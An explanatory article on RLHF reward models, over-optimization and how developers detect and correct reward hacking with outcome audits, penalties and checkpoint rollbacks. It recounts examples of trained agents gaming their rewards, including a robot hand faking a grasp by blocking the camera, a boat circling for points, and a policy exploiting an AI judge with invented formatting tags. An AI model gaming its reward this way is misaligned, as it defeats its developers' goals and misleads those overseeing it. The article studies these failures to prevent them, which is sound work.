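# Correcting a policy trained on an imperfect reward model with feedback from the outside world

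## What a reward model is, and the three places where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which include much of what people want from a chatbot, such as clear explanations, tactful emails and code that a colleague can maintain. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps. People evaluate samples of the system's output, a second model learns to imitate those evaluations, and the developers then adjust the system so that its outputs score highly on the second model. In practice, developers repeat these steps.

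The *policy* is the system being trained, a rule that gives each possible output a probability depending on the prompt. The *reward model* is the model that imitates the evaluations. The *true objective* is what the developers want from the policy. No available signal measures it perfectly, so they optimize a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A reward model's score and the share of tests that a program passes are both proxies.

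Training against a proxy usually helps at first, but past some point the proxy score can keep rising while the true objective falls. This is called *over-optimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In *reward hacking*, a closely related problem, the policy gets a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

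### From comparisons to a score

The usual raw material is pairs. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers use a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

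If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number after processing the prompt and the whole answer. During training, the model scores both answers in a pair, and the loss is −log P(the rater's choice). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the reverse order. The comparisons for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were largely reused for ChatGPT, covered about 33,000 prompts.

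Scores of this kind have no fixed zero point. Adding ten to every answer's score doesn't change any predicted comparison, so a score of 6.2 means nothing on its own. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, by its calibration, and by the behavior it leads to.

The single score also hides differences between people. In the data, two raters who disagree for good reasons can look much like one careless rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result of pooling many raters' comparisons depends on whom the developers sampled and how the loss function weighs their answers, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

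### Optimizing against the score

The developers now let the policy answer prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more probable. With nothing else in the objective, this can carry the policy a long way from anything the raters ever compared, into regions where the reward model's scores are guesses. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting point:

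average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. An output that has become a hundred times more probable contributes log 100, about 4.6, each time the policy produces it. The developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point, leaving it less room to change in ways that increase reward.

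This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each output y

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log(new / old) − reward / β. Write reward / β as log exp(reward / β) and move it inside the first logarithm. Then add and subtract log Z. What remains is the KL divergence between the new policy and the distribution above, minus log Z, which does not depend on the new policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the solution is unique. By the same argument, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows, any other policy falls short of the best value by exactly β times its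 divergence from the optimum.

The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) control theorists had it in the 2000s, before researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. (Readers who go to the technical papers should check the notation, because several of them attach β to the reward, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.)

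The formula weights an answer by its score, whether or not the score is correct. Suppose that 99% of the policy's answers to some prompt are sound and score 1, while 1% are faulty and should score 0, but the reward model gives the faulty ones 4. The optimal policy then produces a faulty answer 17% of the time at β = 1, 80% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.25. If the faulty answers had scored 0, their share would have been below 0.5% in every case. In general, overrating one answer by an amount e multiplies its odds against the correctly scored answers by exp(e / β). Errors do harm when they differ between answers to the same prompt, since Z cancels an error shared by all of them. The most harmful are errors on outputs that were rare at the start, which the raters had probably never seen.

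*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that if no score is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the policy tilted by the true scores and the policy tilted by the learned scores is at most 2ε / β (in the notation used here). This bound is reassuring when ε is small relative to β. But ε is the largest error on any output, and the usual check of a reward model, its accuracy on a sample of comparisons, is an average. A reward model can predict 90% of comparisons correctly and still be very wrong about an output that no rater has seen.

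How well the KL penalty protects the true objective depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true value plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above some size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true value than it. These policies shift a tiny amount of probability onto rare outputs with enormous errors, which greatly raises the average proxy reward while barely increasing the KL divergence.

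Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is only slightly reassuring, because the good result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not.

Real training only approximates the formula, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes as an idealized form of what reinforcement learning does. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't identify which scores are wrong, so that information has to come from another source.

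### Three errors and the evidence that exposes them

Put the reward model's score, the rater's judgment and the true value of an answer on one scale, for the sake of argument. Then

score − true value = (score − rater's judgment) + (rater's judgment − true value)

The first bracketed term is *reward-model error*, the difference between the score and the judgment the reward model was supposed to predict. The second is *rater error*, the difference between the person's judgment and how well the answer serves them. To avoid both, developers can use an *outcome signal*, which is evidence of what an output did in the world or in some environment, obtained without using the reward model. This signal often comes from a *verifier*, a procedure such as a test suite that accepts or rejects an output. But the recorded outcome also differs from the true objective, and this difference is *outcome-measure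 error*.

An invented example shows how the three problems differ. A shop owner asks a coding assistant for a function that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. The policy's first answer has tidy comments and a confident explanation, but the code never reads the second list. The reward model still scores it highly because well-explained answers usually won the training comparisons. Any programmer who read the function would quickly reject it. This is reward-model error, and developers can expose it with more human labels by showing raters a new batch of high-scoring answers and counting how often they disagree with the scores.

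Suppose they do so and retrain, and the policy now writes a function that reads both lists and matches customers by email address. The reward model scores it highly and the rater approves it, but the function treats all customers without an email address as one person and deletes all but one of them. More labels from the same sort of rater would only confirm the mistake, whereas running the code on a list with some blank addresses would expose it.

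Rater error of this kind is well documented. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into code, and another in which evaluators of AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. They also describe a robot hand whose raters saw only flat images. It learned to put itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping it. A labeler may also reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). More careful raters would help with some of this, but the summary experiment suggests that time and care would not prevent every error.

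In the shop example, the developers add tests with blank email addresses and train the policy to pass them. The third answer scores highly, satisfies the rater and passes every test. When the owner runs it, it merges a married couple who share an email address into one customer, and does the same to four people who order through one office account. Some of them stop receiving invoices. Nobody had written a test for shared addresses, so the code could pass every test without doing what the owner needed. Rerunning the same tests would not have revealed the problem. Detecting it requires another measure that misses different errors, such as the number of customers in the billing ledger before and after the merge, or the complaints that arrive a month later.

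When a high-scoring answer fails a test, the reward model may have mispredicted the raters, the raters may have misjudged the code, or the test may be wrong and reject good code. If the test is sound, showing the same answer to a rater distinguishes the first two cases. The error is in the reward model if the rater rejects the answer, and in the rater's judgment if the rater approves it. More labels can repair a reward model that predicts its raters badly, but if the raters are mistaken, more labels train the reward model to imitate their mistake more closely.

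Outcome-measure error can occur without raters or a reward model. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route. It counted these points correctly, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

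OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. In this case the environment's own score was unreliable, and a person watching the screen would have been the independent measure. The value of a second source of evidence depends on whether it shares the faults of the first, so outcomes are not automatically better evidence than human judgment.

Correcting a policy with outside evidence is therefore a loop. The developers optimize the policy against the current reward, observe what its outputs do, and compare those outcomes with the scores and with the raters' judgments. Then they correct whichever part was wrong, which may mean new labels, a different reward or a better test, and repeat the process. They have to repeat it because each correction changes what the policy produces. In the shop, the blank-address fault appeared only after the policy had stopped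 writing code that ignored the second list, so labels gathered on the first answer could not have revealed it. The evidence has to come from *on-policy data*, which means outputs from the current version of the policy.

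## How to tell when a rising score no longer means better results

The reward model's average score can keep rising after the outputs have stopped improving, so developers also need to measure the same outputs without the reward model at several points during training. Gao and colleagues made the first careful comparison of this kind, and most later work builds on their curves.

### The gold-model curves

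Human labels are expensive, and measuring effects this small takes many of them, so Gao's team used the gold model instead. This model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

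They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but the selected answers follow a different distribution. Their KL divergence from the policy's own distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. It is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

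Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy's average gold score is 0, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β × exp(α/β − 1).

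In an invented example, the gain from best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain from reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4 for best-of-n and d = 20 for reinforcement learning.

The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL values from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

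A gap between the proxy score and the gold score is no reason to stop. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the true score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the true score mainly to the drift described earlier, towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher, and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. The warning sign is therefore a true score that flattens or falls while the proxy keeps rising.

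### What later work adds, and what a gold model cannot show

Gao's team found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one, in which the peak gold score grows like the square root of log M for M comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the paper's model the labels carry no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

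More data therefore helps only a little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by 22%. The KL divergence worth allowing grows like log M, so the same increase in data justifies about 4.6 more nats. The curve fitted well in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about equally well. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

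A fixed KL limit doesn't transfer reliably between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes from one family with an objective that rewards randomness and has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not. Gao's team compared two policy sizes and found that both peaked at nearly the same KL, so whether a limit transfers probably depends on the training method too.

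Gold-model experiments define the gold score as the truth, so they contain no rater error or outcome-measure error and measure only how reward-model error grows. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. A gold model is also a rough stand-in for people. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) correctly predicted 75.2% of held-out human preferences, which the paper describes as high. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same answers, their scores will agree on the outputs that a person should check.

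### When success and a particular failure rise together

The gold curves also show only an average, and average results can keep improving while the policy learns a new fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from robotics.

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer estimates the probability that the robot succeeded from eight camera frames and the instruction. The team trained a robot policy in simulation with this score as the reward. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then used the simulator's records to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure (the robot pulls open the upper drawer and fails at the task) or another kind of failure.

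They also ran the policies on a physical robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row below. Each simulation figure is the starting rate plus the average change after training.

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
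| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On the physical robot, the two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. That interval is wide, but all three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on completion. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern in simulation.

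A developer who looked only at the success rate would have been pleased with the Robometer runs. The reward model's accuracy looked fine as well. If one picks a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were other failures, mostly attempts that got nowhere, and those are easy to recognize. Against them the figure was 91.4%. Against wrong-object failures it was 53.9%, hardly better than a coin toss. The pooled figure is just the weighted average:

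0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Rescoring stored frames with a different instruction, which named the top drawer, showed that Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether a drawer was opened but not which one. This is reward-model error, since anyone watching the video could see the mistake, and a few dozen labels on well-chosen attempts would have revealed it.

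### A check before training starts

The fault was predictable from the starting policy's own attempts. Under the closed-form optimum described earlier, each attempt gains or loses probability according to its score. When optimization is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the attempts it competes with. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, because they only have to outscore the typical attempt, which is poor for an untrained policy.

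Luo and colleagues therefore propose checking a candidate reward model by running the starting policy once, labeling each attempt by type, scoring every attempt with the model, and comparing the average score of each type.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of attempts succeed, 15% act on the wrong object and 65% fail in other ways, and that their average scores are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.16 + 0.1125 + 0.13, or about 0.40. Wrong-object failures score 0.75, far above it, so the check flags the reward model. To see how much damage to expect at β = 0.5 (the weight of the KL penalty again), multiply each share by exp(score / β):

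success: 0.20 × exp(1.6) = 0.99

wrong object: 0.15 × exp(1.5) = 0.67

other failure: 0.65 × exp(0.4) = 0.97

Dividing each by their sum, 2.63, gives about 38%, 26% and 37%. Success and wrong-object failures have both nearly doubled. With true completion rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the same calculation gives about 65%, 7% and 29%.

Raising the wrong-object score slightly, from 0.75 to 0.85, puts it above the score for success. At β = 0.5, success still rises from 20% to 36%, but wrong-object failures rise from 15% to 30%. Loosening the penalty to β = 0.1 brings success to 45% and wrong-object failures to 55%. At β = 0.05, success drops back to 33% and wrong-object failures reach 67%. The true score falls only at this last step, long after wrong-object failures have started to increase. Luo's team also saw the true score fall, in a restricted setup where training could only choose among 24 fixed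 noise inputs to the policy. In one run, one optimizer increased wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

It takes some thought to decide which other outcomes an outcome competes with. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so it stacked the wrong cube in place of the right one, and wrong-cube stacks had to be compared with successes alone. Before training, the team predicted trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

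The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo's team had made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Luo's team credits Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia with using the same condition to explain how RLHF makes language models more sycophantic.

The calculation predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the main Robometer study, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and they rose by 10.2 with training. Training can also create behavior that the starting policy never showed, and the check can't cover a failure that nobody has thought to label. A clean result is a reason to begin training, but monitoring still has to continue.

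When the check flags a reward model, a tighter KL penalty only slows the problem. *CriticHack* changes the reward model's input instead. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again, and passes them to the same reward model, Robometer. If the instruction doesn't name the upper drawer, opening it then scores little, because the drawer hasn't moved in the new frames. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

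Training on this reward matched the results of training on the completion signal, as the last row of the table shows. Controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly every successful attempt nudged another drawer. The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore a scene, and someone must first identify the fault.

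### Auditing with few outcome labels

Outside a simulator, each outcome label costs money or takes time to collect, so a developer may have a few hundred outcomes alongside many thousands of reward-model scores. An estimate based on the scores alone is precise but may be wrong. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates this with a model whose true accuracy is 73.3%. Labels from an automatic rater on 5,000 examples give an estimate of around 70%, with a margin of error of only about 1.3 points, which excludes the true value. A hundred human labels give an unbiased estimate, but with a margin of almost 9 points.

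Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. The scores supply an average over many outputs, and the labels measure how wrong that average is:

estimated outcome = average score on all the unlabeled outputs + average of (outcome − score) on the labeled ones

Suppose the reward model scores 20,000 outputs of the current policy at 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers draw 400 more outputs at random and run the real test on them. These average 0.71 on the reward model, but only 52% pass. The reward model's scores for these outputs are therefore 0.19 too high on average, so the policy's estimated pass rate is 0.70 − 0.19 = 0.51, or 51%.

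The standard error is

√(variance of (outcome − score) / labeled outputs + variance of score / unlabeled outputs)

With 400 labels alone and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.5/√400 = 0.025. If the difference between outcome and score has a standard deviation of 0.3, using the scores as well reduces the error from the labels to 0.3/√400 = 0.015, and with 20,000 scores, the error from the scores adds almost nothing. The 95% margin shrinks from about 5 points to 3. Reaching that margin with labels alone would take about 1,100 labels.

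This method doesn't assume the reward model is good, and a bad one only makes the interval wider. But the labeled outputs must come from the same distribution as the rest, so in practice developers should draw them at random from the current policy's outputs. Labels from user complaints, the highest-scoring answers or last week's checkpoint measure the reward model's error on a different distribution. Developers must also keep the audit labels out of the reward model's training data, or its errors on them will look too small. Raw reward-model scores have no fixed zero, so developers should first use older labels to convert them to the outcome's scale.

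How many labels the method saves depends on how closely the scores track them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots, using simulated trials as the scores and a random selection of real trials as the labels. It saved 20–25% of the hardware trials, far less than in the invented example, and nothing when the simulator was too unlike reality. Over-optimization can also eliminate the savings during training. Once the policy has pushed every output's score close to the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad, and the standard deviation of the differences between labels and scores climbs back to that of the labels. A rise in this standard deviation from one checkpoint to the next is therefore a warning that the scores may be becoming less informative.

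Reward models are often reliable on some kinds of output and poor on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups and makes the correction separately in each, which can narrow the confidence interval considerably. The groups must be defined by something known before labeling, such as the type of task. For a coding assistant, a developer might separate bug fixes from new features and use more of the labels where the scores have been least accurate.

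The labels have to record the type of failure. If they had recorded only success or failure, none of this would have caught the drawer fault, because success really was rising. A plain count may be the best available estimate of how often one type of failure occurs, since a score that doesn't separate wrong-object failures from successes is little help in counting them. With 400 labels at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 14% to 25% is about four standard errors and hard to miss, while a rise from 17% to 20% is only about one and could easily be chance. If a failure never appears among 400 random outputs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Developers therefore have to search deliberately for rare and serious failures, and they have to keep the results of that search separate from the random sample.

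### When to halt and when to roll back

At each checkpoint, a developer should record the average reward-model score, the KL divergence from the starting policy, the audited outcome with its margin of error, the spread of the differences between outcome and score, and the rate of each labeled failure type. Using the same held-out prompts each time makes comparisons between checkpoints less noisy.

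Successes also need to be split into clean ones and ones with side effects. In *CriticHack*, success rose by about 10 points over eight Robometer runs from the main starting policy, but half of that gain came from attempts where the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further open. With the completion signal, about three quarters of the gain was clean. Similarly, if a coding assistant passed the tests but deleted an unrelated file, a plain pass rate would count that as an improvement.

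Stopping training is easiest to justify when the audited outcome has stopped improving but the score is still rising. Waiting for the outcome to fall clearly is wasteful because the gold curves are flat near the top. With reinforcement learning, a policy 20% past the peak distance has lost only 2% of the peak gain, which is too little for an audit of ordinary size to detect. At twice the peak distance, it has lost 39%. If several checkpoints have outcomes too close to tell apart, it makes sense to keep the one nearest the starting policy.

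Each type of failure needs its own limit, written down before the run, and training should stop if the failure rate crosses it, even if average success is at a record high. Some alarms will be false. Checking five failure types at ten checkpoints makes fifty comparisons, and at a 2.5% false-alarm rate, about one will cross its limit by chance. A sensible response to an alarm is to pause training, label a fresh random sample, and roll back if the failure rate is still elevated. For a failure as serious as deleting a user's data, one verified case should be enough to justify rolling back.

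The natural place to roll back to is the last checkpoint at which the outcome had improved and every failure type was within its limit. Sometimes there isn't one. Luo and colleagues also trained a policy that had already had some training on learned rewards, and measured it four times along the way:

| Training iteration | KL per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
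|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The two rose together from the start, so an earlier checkpoint would only have given less of both. The KL column would not have shown the problem either, since in the main study the policies trained on Robometer and on the completion signal ended at almost the same distance from their starting point, 2.46 and 2.33. In a case like this, rolling back undoes the damage, but training against the same reward would repeat it, so the reward has to change before training resumes.

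After choosing a checkpoint, the developers should audit it again with new labels. The best of ten noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how good the policy is.

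## Deciding whether to use outcome feedback, and which kind

Training on outcomes takes far more labels than an audit does. A team whose policy has begun to over-optimize may therefore prefer to limit the optimization without collecting new labels. The KL penalty does this, and several proposed alternatives work better in experiments.

### Limiting optimization without new evidence

One early alternative was to train several reward models and distrust the answers they disagree about. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the models score an answer at 4.0, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 0.5. The average is 3.26. The other two rules are more cautious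 and penalize the answer more for its one low score, giving 0.5 for the lowest score and about 2.3 for the average minus half the variance.

The experiments followed Gao's gold-model setup, and in some of them the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the cautious rules eliminated over-optimization. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or up to about 75% with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

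Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. But models trained on the same labels can all overrate it. If the raters approved the code that deleted customers without email addresses, all five models would learn to score it highly, and the variance between their scores would be close to zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the starting policy. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars shared a highway with human drivers, and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes in normal traffic. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on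 the ramps waiting indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy, and call their correlation r. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs, minus one. To prove the bound, we write the proxy as r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error, where the error has variance one and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the starting policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Solving for the true reward gives the bound.

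With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.2 and a χ² of 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.44 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the guaranteed rise would be zero.

The chi-squared penalty punishes raising the probability of initially rare outputs much more than the KL penalty does. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and about 100 to χ². The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages shifting a little probability onto rare outputs with enormous reward errors, a shift that the KL penalty allows.

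For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the distribution of situations the policy reaches as well as to its actions. If a policy gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin each time than the starting policy would, its actions stay close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

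| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every penalty prevented disaster, and in traffic and glucose control the chi-squared penalty also closed about 85% of the gap between the starting policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed about 11%, and the best variant of any kind closed about 20%. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause, and a penalty can't add it, which may explain the difference. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The chatbot's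 "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw's team did not train on because they found that it, too, could be hacked.

The theory sets the strength of the penalty from r, which a team can't estimate without measuring the true reward on some outputs. Choosing the best strength by experiment also requires such measurements.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work from the idea that hacks often occupy narrow peaks of the reward. If similar answers have similar true values, then a large gap between the scores of two nearly identical answers must contain an error. Their method steers training away from such peaks by maximizing

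average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. The program calculates the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, and calculates it again to measure how the steepness changes. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the more than seven seconds needed to generate the answers.

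Ackermann's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, and a language model of the same size judged its answers. Accuracy started at 37.5%. It fell to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a smaller version of the experiment, the unregularized policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

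In the same experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 72.9% without regularization when its reward came from a simple rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. Adding gradient regularization raised this to 75.7%. Even without regularization, the rule produced better results than the inaccurate judge did with the best regularization. These are single runs, but the smaller model, which the team trained three times, showed the same ranking.

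Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor a peak that is flat but wrong. They didn't observe this, but a consistent human bias might cause it. If raters prefer a confident tone, a reward model may overrate all confident answers by a similar amount, leaving no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

None of these methods can reveal an error that the reward model and the starting policy share. For example, two shops might each need code to clean up a customer list. In the first shop's list, the entries without email addresses are different people, while in the second's they are all copies of one test account. Raters who don't check this approve the same code for both shops, so the reward models, ensembles and starting policies are identical, and so are the ensemble scores, divergences and gradients. Training therefore produces the same policy for both, and its code works correctly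 for the second shop but deletes real customers from the first shop's list. Only evidence about the customers can distinguish the two cases.

### Five kinds of outcome signal

The ratings below are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Signal | Validity | Noise | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Policy's influence on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs, checking proofs | High for what the test or theorem covers | Low | Seconds to minutes | Code, formal mathematics | Low per check; good tests are expensive to write | Low with hidden tests on a separate machine; high if the policy can edit them |
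| Simulators, physical measurement | As good as the simulator or the choice of quantity | Low in simulation, moderate on hardware | Seconds to weeks | Robotics, engineering, laboratory work | Low in simulation, high on hardware | Moderate: the policy can exploit simulator faults or obstruct a sensor |
| User behavior | Often weak: clicks also reflect habit and flattery | High | Seconds to days | Any product in use | Low | High: the output acts directly on the user |
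| Later consequences | Often closest to the true objective | High: many other causes intervene | Weeks to years | Only outputs that someone can trace | High | Low for a single answer; higher for an agent that keeps acting until the measurement |
| Expert audits | Good if the expert investigates the result | Moderate: experts disagree | Hours to weeks | Most tasks, but few outputs | Very high | Moderate: a persuasive presentation can sway the expert |

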